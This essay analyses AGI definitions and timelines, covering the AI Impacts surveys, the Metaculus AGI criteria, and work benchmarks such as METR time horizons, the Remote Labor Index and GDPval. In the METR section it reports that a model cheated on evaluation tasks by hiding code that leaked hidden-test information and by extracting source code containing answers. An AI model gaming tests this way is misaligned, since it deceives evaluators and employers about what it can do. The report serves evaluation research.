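The gap doesn't disappear if one drops the curves and looks at what people wrote. These are the median raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

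| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

So the typical respondent put FAOL 35 to 50 years after HLMI, and the rest of the 69-year gap comes from how the answers were combined.

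### Why there should be no gap

An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Grace and colleagues therefore write that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. If anything, the FAOL wording is easier to satisfy, because it ends by requiring only that for any occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task". On a strict reading, FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

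Other answers in the survey are inconsistent in the same way. In Grace and colleagues' chart of all the milestones, HLMI comes before the full automation of surgeons and of AI researchers, and before machines solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. HLMI requires machines to accomplish "every task", which includes solving such a problem, so HLMI can't come first. The FAOL question therefore can't be the source of all the inconsistency.

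Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but the data are evidence against some of the possible explanations.

### Different people, or careless ones

Different groups answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, but the gap between their dates is very unlikely to mean that the FAOL group was simply more sceptical. Respondents were assigned at random, in samples of 1,714 and 774, and the gap has the same direction in every round. The choice of conferences also doesn't matter much. When Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two conferences in the 2022 survey with those from the venues added in 2023, the HLMI dates differed by about three months and the FAOL dates by about six years.

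Because separate groups answered the two questions, no individual gave contradictory answers. A researcher who saw both questions might well give the same date for both.

Some respondents were certainly careless. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers, about 3% of the total, because they gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. But random carelessness would make answers differ in both directions, and the answers compared here differ in the same direction every time.

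It is more plausible that respondents skimmed the definitions. Grace and colleagues estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes. Respondents who skimmed would have relied on the names, and might have taken "high-level machine intelligence" to mean a very clever computer and "full automation of labor" to mean a world without jobs.

### Single tasks and whole jobs

Respondents may have read "task" as something short and separate. In the earlier example of company accounts, a machine might beat an accountant at matching payments to invoices, classifying expenses and drafting the notes, while a person still decides what to do next and notices when two results don't fit together. A respondent who reads "task" this way would say that machines can do every task but that nobody has automated the accountant's job.

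Under this reading, the machine does each task unaided, but a person connects the tasks. FAOL doesn't allow this help, because connecting the tasks is part of the occupation. If respondents had this reading in mind, the two questions allow different amounts of human involvement, even though both contain the word "unaided", and the 69-year gap would partly reflect that difference.

Some indirect evidence supports it. Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level performance while they had worked in it, and extrapolated at a constant rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is what one would expect if people answering about HLMI were thinking of the separate problems that researchers work on. However, nobody asked the respondents how they understood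 the word "task".

The HLMI group may also have overlooked physical work. The FAOL group was unlikely to do so, because it had just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants would be automated. But when the FAOL group named occupations that it expected to be among the last to be automated, manual trades did not lead the list. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39.

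### Adoption, and a mistake in the RAND study

Employers take time to replace people, and a respondent thinking about jobs may add that time to the forecast without noticing. The raw answers fit this fairly well, since the typical FAOL answer trails the typical HLMI answer by 35 years at the 10% level and by 50 years at the other two. That is somewhat longer than the two to four decades American factories needed to benefit from electricity. But the same pattern would appear if respondents thought whole jobs were harder to automate, so it can't show which explanation is right.

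Sarma and colleagues write in their RAND study that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". This is wrong, because FAOL is defined by whether such machines could be built, and respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both FAOL and HLMI. RAND's reading would explain the gap between the two estimates, since deployment would be expected to follow capability. But it would also lead readers to conclude that researchers expect capable machines in 2047 and then a 69-year wait for employers to use them, which no respondent was asked about.

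The mistake is still weak evidence of how respondents read the FAOL question. Analysts who had months to work on the subject took it to include deployment, so some respondents with 16 minutes for the whole survey probably did too.

### The order of the questions and the assumption of peace

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can change these forecasts substantially. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Asked how likely the automation of shop assistants was by 2043, the median respondent said 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

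The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in two such ways. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could allow for wars and bans. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the HLMI average is 80% in 2110, when the FAOL average reaches 50%. For disruption to explain that whole difference, the FAOL group would have had to give a 37.5% chance to a disaster that prevents full automation altogether (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The same discount would put the FAOL average at about 31% in 2047, when the HLMI average is 50%, but it is still only 20% in 2051. By this rough calculation, the assumption can explain at most part of the gap.

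The order of the questions looks more important. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. After giving a late date for that job, they couldn't consistently give an earlier one for all jobs. The HLMI group had no such prompt. One might have led them to give later dates, since respondents asked about a single hard task, solving a Millennium Prize problem, gave a later date for it than others gave for all tasks together.

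Most likely, therefore, people answering about HLMI pictured many separate intellectual tasks and didn't search for the hardest, while people answering about FAOL thought of a particular job that is hard to automate, and some of them added time for employers to adopt the technology. A future survey could easily test the first part of this explanation by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task and estimate when machines will be able to do it before they answer about HLMI.

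Adamczewski's remedy is to treat the two questions as versions of one question and pool the answers with equal weight. Using medians, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has a good practical reason for pooling, which is that the earlier HLMI date has come to be treated as the survey's result. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for either milestone; six of these gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The pooled date is a fair summary of what researchers said when asked about machines replacing people in general. It is less useful for learning what they think about a particular threshold, because it averages over any differences in how the two groups understood the questions.

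### Other surveys, other thresholds

An earlier survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, also used the name "high-level machine intelligence", but for a lower threshold. Their machine had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It could fail at the hardest professions and only had to match an ordinary worker in the others. The definition includes no conditions on cost or help. A typical human professional has colleagues and a supervisor, so a machine with the same support might qualify.

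The shared name has caused confusion. In describing the gap in the 2023 survey, Sarma and colleagues contrast FAOL with Müller and Bostrom's wording, as if Grace and colleagues had used it. This makes the 69-year gap seem less strange than it is, since one would expect machines to be able to do "most professions" well before all of them.

AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the 50% date for HLMI is now 2042 and the date for FAOL is 2098. The gap has shrunk to 56 years, and the survey's researchers are still unsure why it is so large. They invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them.

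Respondents to the fourth round answered in December 2024, 21 months before the results came out, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The survey's organisers also think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample. These researchers see new systems first, though they also have a commercial interest in the subject.

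The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Sarma et al., November 2025) reports the first results. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast concerns AI's effects on society and doesn't specify how much of the work people would still be doing. On whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Experts disagree this widely even about one task with a clear result, so vague definitions can't be the only reason their dates for HLMI and FAOL are so spread out.

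Some researchers say that AGI already exists if it is defined by a looser threshold than HLMI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks nobody had trained it to do. In this small sample, 22.3% of the researchers (23 people) said that AGI exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. "A wide range" of tasks is a far easier standard than HLMI's "every" task, and the definition does not require the system to work unaided, so a respondent could count an assistant whose mistakes a person fixes.

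### The comparison that is missing

The word "unaided" may not explain the difference between the forecasts in the Cybernews poll and the AI Impacts survey. The two also differ in the range of tasks, the standard of performance, the mention of cost, the respondents and the date, and any of these could move a forecast by years.

None of these surveys has varied human help alone. Grace and colleagues randomly varied many other features, including whether respondents gave years or probabilities and how the questions about human extinction were phrased, but every version of the HLMI and FAOL questions includes the word "unaided". The surveys therefore contain no estimate of how many years the requirement that machines be unaided adds to the forecasts. They can show how sensitive answers are to wording and how researchers' opinions shift over time when the wording stays fixed. The fall in the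 HLMI date from 2061 to 2042 is good evidence of such a shift.

The next survey could give half of its HLMI group the current definition and the other half a version in which a human expert may correct the machine's work. The second version would have to limit the correction, say to one hour for every ten that the job takes a person now, because otherwise the expert could do the whole job. It would also have to include the expert's pay in the cost, so that "more cheaply" meant the same thing in both versions. With as many respondents as in 2023, each version would get about 850 answers. The organisers should report the difference in probability for particular years as well as the difference in dates, because when the probability curve is flat, a gap of a few percentage points can correspond to a gap of decades.

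## Metaculus questions on general AI

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had to interpret "every task" and "unaided" themselves. Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can make forecasts, uses lists of tests instead. Its users predict when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will arrive. In late October 2026, the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system (about 1,800 forecasters) and 8 November 2030 for the general one (about 1,900).

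Neither list has an overall rule about human help, though the wording of some tests rules out particular kinds.

### Four tests for weakly general AI

The weakly general question dates from January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a "single unified software system" that could pass four tests, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

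- **Conversation.** The system reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner chatbot contest.
- **Common sense.** It scores at least 90% on Winograd problems, which turn on what a pronoun refers to. In "The lorry didn't fit under the bridge because it was too low", the reader has to work out that "it" is the bridge.
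- **School mathematics.** Working from images of the pages, it reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **A video game.** It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

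"Unified" means the system is integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name objects on the screen while it plays. The clause excludes a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player "cobbled together" under one name. But a developer could train one large model on pronoun problems, mathematics and this game. The model would have no separate game-playing part and could talk about its play, so it might satisfy the wording while being poor at most other things.

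Defenders of the criteria are probably right that a system able to do four such different things without special training would have to be fairly general, but the wording doesn't rule out special training. It only limits how many SAT exams the training data may include and how long the system may play the Atari game.

### A two-hour conversation and a model car

The tests for the first general system are harder. According to the March 2026 wording in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only "some humans" need to be able to complete them. The Turing test lasts two hours and allows text, images and audio. The organisers must tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and expose the machine.

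The robotics test is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions a person could read. The system must also average 90% on a multiple-choice exam, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, that covers 57 subjects. The last test, in programming, requires 90% accuracy on the interview-level problems in the APPS collection. As with the weakly general question, one unified system must pass all the tests.

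### Help that the wording permits

The robot has to assemble the car "autonomously". People may give it instructions and equip it with suitable arms and hands, but presumably they may not guide it or reseat a part that it has fitted badly. However, a single successful demonstration is enough, so a team could adjust the robot's software after each of 50 failed attempts and submit the 51st, during which nobody corrected it.

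The programming test is stricter because it counts only the system's first answer to each problem, so nobody can generate ten programs and submit the best. In the weakly general question, the exam and the game restrict the system's inputs, so a person can't type out the mathematics problems or supply a map of the game.

The criteria don't specify whether a custom harness may keep notes on rooms that the system has already explored, or pause the game while the system chooses its next move. They also don't specify whether a model that has read walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge counts as having learned the game from the screen.

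Prompts are another gap in the Metaculus wording. A trader on *AGI When?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, cites an experiment in which participants took GPT-4.5 for the real person 73% of the time. The experimenters had prompted the model to act human. The Metaculus wording seems to allow such prompting, although someone had to work out which instructions would make the model convincing.

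A forecast can state limits on human involvement. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions that include AI creating a video game from a one-paragraph prompt. Some games on sale are advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but the review's author suspects that most of them took more human iteration than the prediction allows, which would be a reason not to count them.

The weakly general question can resolve through a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. A developer could therefore settle the question without publishing a test, and the judges might have to decide afterward how much human help was acceptable.

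### How current models would do

In February 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests in the weakly general AI question as met, leaving only the Atari game, according to the news aggregator Blockchain News. In that account, the passes came from more than one model, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the question requires a single system to pass all four tests.

| Requirement | Current frontier models | Main reason |
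|---|---|---|
| Weak: Turing test | Untested in the required form | The GPT-4.5 result comes from five-minute conversations |
| Weak: pronoun problems | Probably met | Mollick counts it as met |
| Weak: SAT mathematics | Score met, training limit probably broken | Old exams are easy to find online |
| Weak: Montezuma's Revenge | Not shown | The one test missing from Mollick's count |
| Weak: all four in one system | Untested | The passes come from different models |
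| General: two-hour Turing test | Untested | Short tests say little about two hours of hostile questions |
| General: model car | Probably fails | Robotics lags behind other abilities |
| General: 57-subject exam | Met | Leading models have scored above 90% since 2024 |
| General: programming | Untested, probably within reach | Models solve many harder problems |
| General: all four in one system | Fails if the robot does | One missing part is enough |

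A system could fail the requirement in the SAT row without lacking the ability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. Such a system can do school mathematics. But a model trained on much of the public internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. To comply, its developer would have to remove them and retrain the model, which would be a great expense just to meet the terms of a forecasting question. The judges could instead waive the limit, so forecasters have to guess whether they would.

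### Two dates that moved in opposite directions

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the early median forecasts for the question on weakly general AI. Metaculus' pages, including *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), give the later medians.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
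| 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | October 2026 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved nine months later, while the date for the first general AI system moved eight months earlier. Something specific to the weakly general question probably pushed its date later, since greater pessimism about AI progress should have moved both dates later. However, the two groups of forecasters are not identical, and a few people changing their minds can shift a median.

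Other forecasts from early 2026 moved in the same direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks named forecasters who predict when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Everyone on its list who updated between January and April 2026 moved the date earlier. The event they were predicting is more demanding than passing four tests that a college graduate finds easy, but it doesn't require AI to play an Atari game, and no one officially rules on whether it has happened.

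Both Metaculus dates then moved earlier between July and October, the date for weakly general AI by almost a year and the date for the first general AI by almost two years. They may move again, since thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes several other forecasters shortening their timelines in November after a METR report on progress at Anthropic.

### How a date recedes while AI improves

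For the weakly general question to resolve, a system must have the abilities, somebody must show or credibly claim that it has all of them, and any judges must accept the claim. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives each of these three steps an 80% chance by the end of 2027, provided that the earlier ones have happened. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so her median resolution date falls just before the end of 2027.

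A year later the models are much better, so she raises the first probability to 95%. But nobody has run the tests, which now look dated, so she lowers the second to 60%. The overall probability is now 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 46%, so her median has moved into 2028 even though she thinks more highly of the models.

The passage of time can have the same effect even if forecasters don't change their opinions. If the chance of an accepted result is p every year, the median wait is n years, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.5. If p is 29%, the median wait is about two years, and it is still about two years after a year without a result. The forecasts followed roughly this pattern for a while. Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in about 21 months in December 2024 and in about 25 months in July 2026.

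Developers have little reason to run the tests, because a score on an old Atari game would not help sell a model and a pass would mainly interest forecasters. The game itself may not be the obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning the game in under 30 minutes, a much tighter limit than 100 hours. In November 2025, its median forecast was April 2026, 19 months before the median for weakly general AI. But only 62 people had made a forecast, and a program that can do nothing else might be enough to resolve the question.

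Metaculus questions about Turing tests have also been difficult to resolve officially. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed with the community at 60% and was still unresolved in December 2024. On a Manifold market about the weakly general question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. Another wouldn't bet because the market relied on the agreement of industry experts, whom the trader considered biased.

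The question on weakly general AI resolves to the day the successful system's abilities first became public, even if the judges accept it much later. In October 2026, forecasters together assigned a quarter of the probability to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may have thought that a qualifying system already existed, while others may not have updated their forecasts.

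### Too strict and too easy

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the first general question as both too strict and too easy. The robotics test makes it too strict, because AI could do remote jobs or help with scientific research before it can build a model car. The question is also too easy because its tests include no long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

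A related question gives a rough idea of how much the strict criteria affect the forecast. In October 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. A month later, the median for the first general AI system was June 2033. The written exam and the programming test can't explain much of that four-year gap, so most of it probably comes from the robot task and the requirement that one system pass every test. This estimate is loose because only 175 people had forecast the Turing test question.

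The forecasters' record only partly supports the complaint about strictness. Todd found that most forecasters underestimated measured progress over the 18 months to October 2026. As a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that forecasters overestimated progress in 2025.

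The weakly general forecasts, by contrast, have so far been too early. The medians of January 2026 and October 2026 both passed without a resolution, as did an October 2025 median that the Manifold market recorded. These misses are weak evidence that forecasters overrated AI, because all three concern the same event, and an event should come later than a well-judged median half the time. They are better evidence that many forecasters underestimated how hard it is to get one system through the list and have it accepted.

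The complaint that the tests are too easy has more support. By Mollick's count, AI had passed three of the four tests for weakly general AI by early 2026, yet the best model in the accounting trial described earlier was only 77.3% accurate. Solving pronoun problems and school mathematics did not mean that AI could close a company's books without correction. A longer list of short tests would have the same weakness, because none of them requires a system to notice and fix its own mistakes over weeks of work.

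Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. 80,000 Hours compares three groups that used the first general criteria. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, gave a 25% chance of such a system by 2048. In 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave about 28% by 2030, and in February 2026 the Metaculus community gave 25% by 2029. Some of the difference is due to the release of ChatGPT between the first two forecasts, and some is due to selection, because Samotsvety and the Metaculus community both attract people with an unusual interest in AI.

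Even Metaculus's own forecasts are hard to reconcile with each other. On a question about how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, the median forecast is 28.1 months. Added to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI, this puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first general system. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the interval question. But the order makes sense if forecasters expect AI to surpass people intellectually before a robot can assemble the Ferrari.

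## Work tests with and without human correction

An AI system can pass many short tests and still be unable to do a job, so some researchers test AI on whole pieces of paid work. METR's time horizon measure is based mainly on software tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, and OpenAI's GDPval uses office work from 44 occupations.

In all three tests the AI works from start to finish without human correction, but employers don't have to use it that way. A system that fails half of its jobs when it works alone can still save time for someone who checks its work and redoes the failures, as long as the checking is quick.

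### How METR times a task

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models when the paper came out, had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

METR measures a task's length by hiring professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them as they do it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The professionals are new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and that someone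 who already knows the code might need much less time.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve gives the chance of success p on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent b sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

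METR's staff choose a harness and adjust it on a separate set of practice tasks, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, and inspect runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the test. But nobody points out mistakes while the agent is working or repairs the result before METR scores it. The time horizon therefore measures performance with a specified task and a harness, but without human correction.

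### Half the time or four times in five

On METR's original suite of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so tasks have to be about a tenth as long for the model to succeed four times in five.

Those two points determine the curve and put b at about 0.58, which means the odds of success fall by a third every time the task doubles in length. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

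Extending the curve to 99% doesn't solve this, because for Opus 4.5 it gives a horizon of about seven seconds, far below the range the test was designed for. The philosopher Toby Ord explores a different curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate halves every h minutes, so p(t) = 0.5^(t/h). That curve puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, but it also predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, over three times the published figure.

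A constant failure rate fits badly partly because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who could tell those groups apart in advance would get a success rate well above 50% by choosing which tasks to give the model.

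The estimates are also imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, which raised the figure for Opus 4.5 by 11% and the figure for GPT-5 by 55%. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for the later Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks that could show the upper limit of its ability. Estimates at the short end of the scale have a separate problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5.

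### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. The model had cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

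| How METR treats the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is wrong if the horizon is meant to describe useful work, because an employer who asks for a working program gains nothing from a stolen answer key. But counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this strong.

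Here too, a supervisor who noticed the exploit after ten minutes could tell the model to stop and do the task properly, and the run might then succeed. METR's rules don't allow this, so the published horizon reflects both what the model can do and how often it follows the rules unsupervised. That combined measure is reasonable for a definition of AGI that requires unaided work, but applying a definition that allows correction requires measuring the two separately.

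### Work that a program can grade

METR published harder tests in November 2026, with results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the main findings. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

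In the same update, the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this with how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

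All the tasks in METR's original suite were of that kind. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to other differences from real work that METR itself had listed: the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require economical use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. Work can also pass an automatic check without being usable. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write code for real open-source projects and then read the code. It passed the projects' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of it was ready to use without a person finishing it.

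In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark chart gives a horizon 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of that gap arises because METR times contractors, who may need up to ten times as long as someone who knows the field. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of about three to be explained by the messiness of real work.

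### Projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses human graders. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files it needs and the freelancer's finished product.

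An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the whole project. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5%. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the time horizon on software tasks has grown many times over since, so the result is a poor guide to what a current agent would score.

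How the index treats unfinished work matters more for a definition of AGI than the early score does. If an agent builds a good 3D model of a house but exports it in a format that the client can't open, the project fails. A client would ask a freelancer for another file, but the index doesn't allow such requests. Its automation rate is therefore lower than the share of projects that an agent could complete with one round of feedback. The size of the difference is unclear because the evaluators judge only the agent's first delivery.

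### Blind comparison with an expert

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's work with a professional's. People with an average of 14 years' experience, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, turned their own work into tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet, a presentation or a care plan. Experts in the same occupation then judge which of two finished products is better, or whether they are equally good, without knowing which is the model's.

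In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 did so in 83%. By November the company was using an internal second version of the test for GPT-6.2, judging by the benchmark list in TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Its newest scores may therefore not be comparable with these.

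A win in a blind comparison doesn't guarantee that the work is acceptable. If the professional's budget contains two errors and the model's contains one, the model can win even though a manager would send both back. A model can also lose with a report that a client would gladly have paid for. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators judge whether the work is acceptable, which is closer to what an employer needs to know.

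In GDPval, people also prepare each task for the model by deciding what the job is, writing the request and gathering the reference files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do better when they get more context, so part of a model's score comes from the well-written request, just as skilled prompting raised the rating of DALL-E 2.

### When it pays to check and redo

Suppose a job takes a person T hours without AI. With AI, she spends s hours giving instructions and r hours reviewing the result. The result is acceptable with probability p, and if it isn't, she does the whole job herself. Her expected time is

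s + r + (1 − p)T

This is less than T when s + r is less than pT, so the AI saves time when

p > (s + r)/T

Suppose a job takes a person 8 hours. Instructing the system takes half an hour, reviewing its work takes one hour, and the person does the job themselves if the system fails. If the system succeeds half the time, the expected time is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 hours, a saving of 2.5 hours. The break-even success rate is 1.5/8, or about 19%, so a system that fails four jobs in five still saves a little time, although few people would call it capable of the work.

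The rule assumes that the review catches every failure and never rejects good work, and that the person's own work is always acceptable. It leaves out the time she spends waiting for the AI.

Patwardhan and colleagues did the same calculation with measured times. Their experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took only a few minutes per task, about 90 times faster than an expert if nobody checks the output. Its work matched or beat the expert's in 39% of comparisons. When an expert reviews the work and redoes the failures, the average time is about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert alone. The estimated cost falls from $361 to about $307. With GPT-5.4's success rate of 83% and the same review time, the average would be about 182 minutes, or 2.2 times faster than the expert alone.

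The formula also shows that a success rate alone doesn't determine how much time an AI saves. Suppose the AI never produces an acceptable result, but each attempt leaves the person with only half of the job to do. In the 8-hour example, she then spends 0.5 + 1 + 4 = 5.5 hours, the same as with the system that succeeds half the time and is useless otherwise. The Remote Labor Index would score the first system at 0% and the second at 50%.

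She can also save time by choosing which jobs to hand over. Suppose the system always succeeds on a third of her jobs, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest. If she knows which are which, she can do the jobs it always fails herself. Jobs in the three groups then take an average of 1.5, 8 and 5.5 hours. The overall average is 5 hours, half an hour less than if she hands over everything.

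As with the monthly accounts, a definition of AGI that allows correction also has to limit it, and a strict limit on human hours would be hard to meet. In the 8-hour example, the person still works 5.5 hours, or 69% of the original time. Even with a perfect system, she would spend 1.5 hours on instructions and review, so a limit of 10% human time could not be met unless those tasks became faster or the review was dropped.

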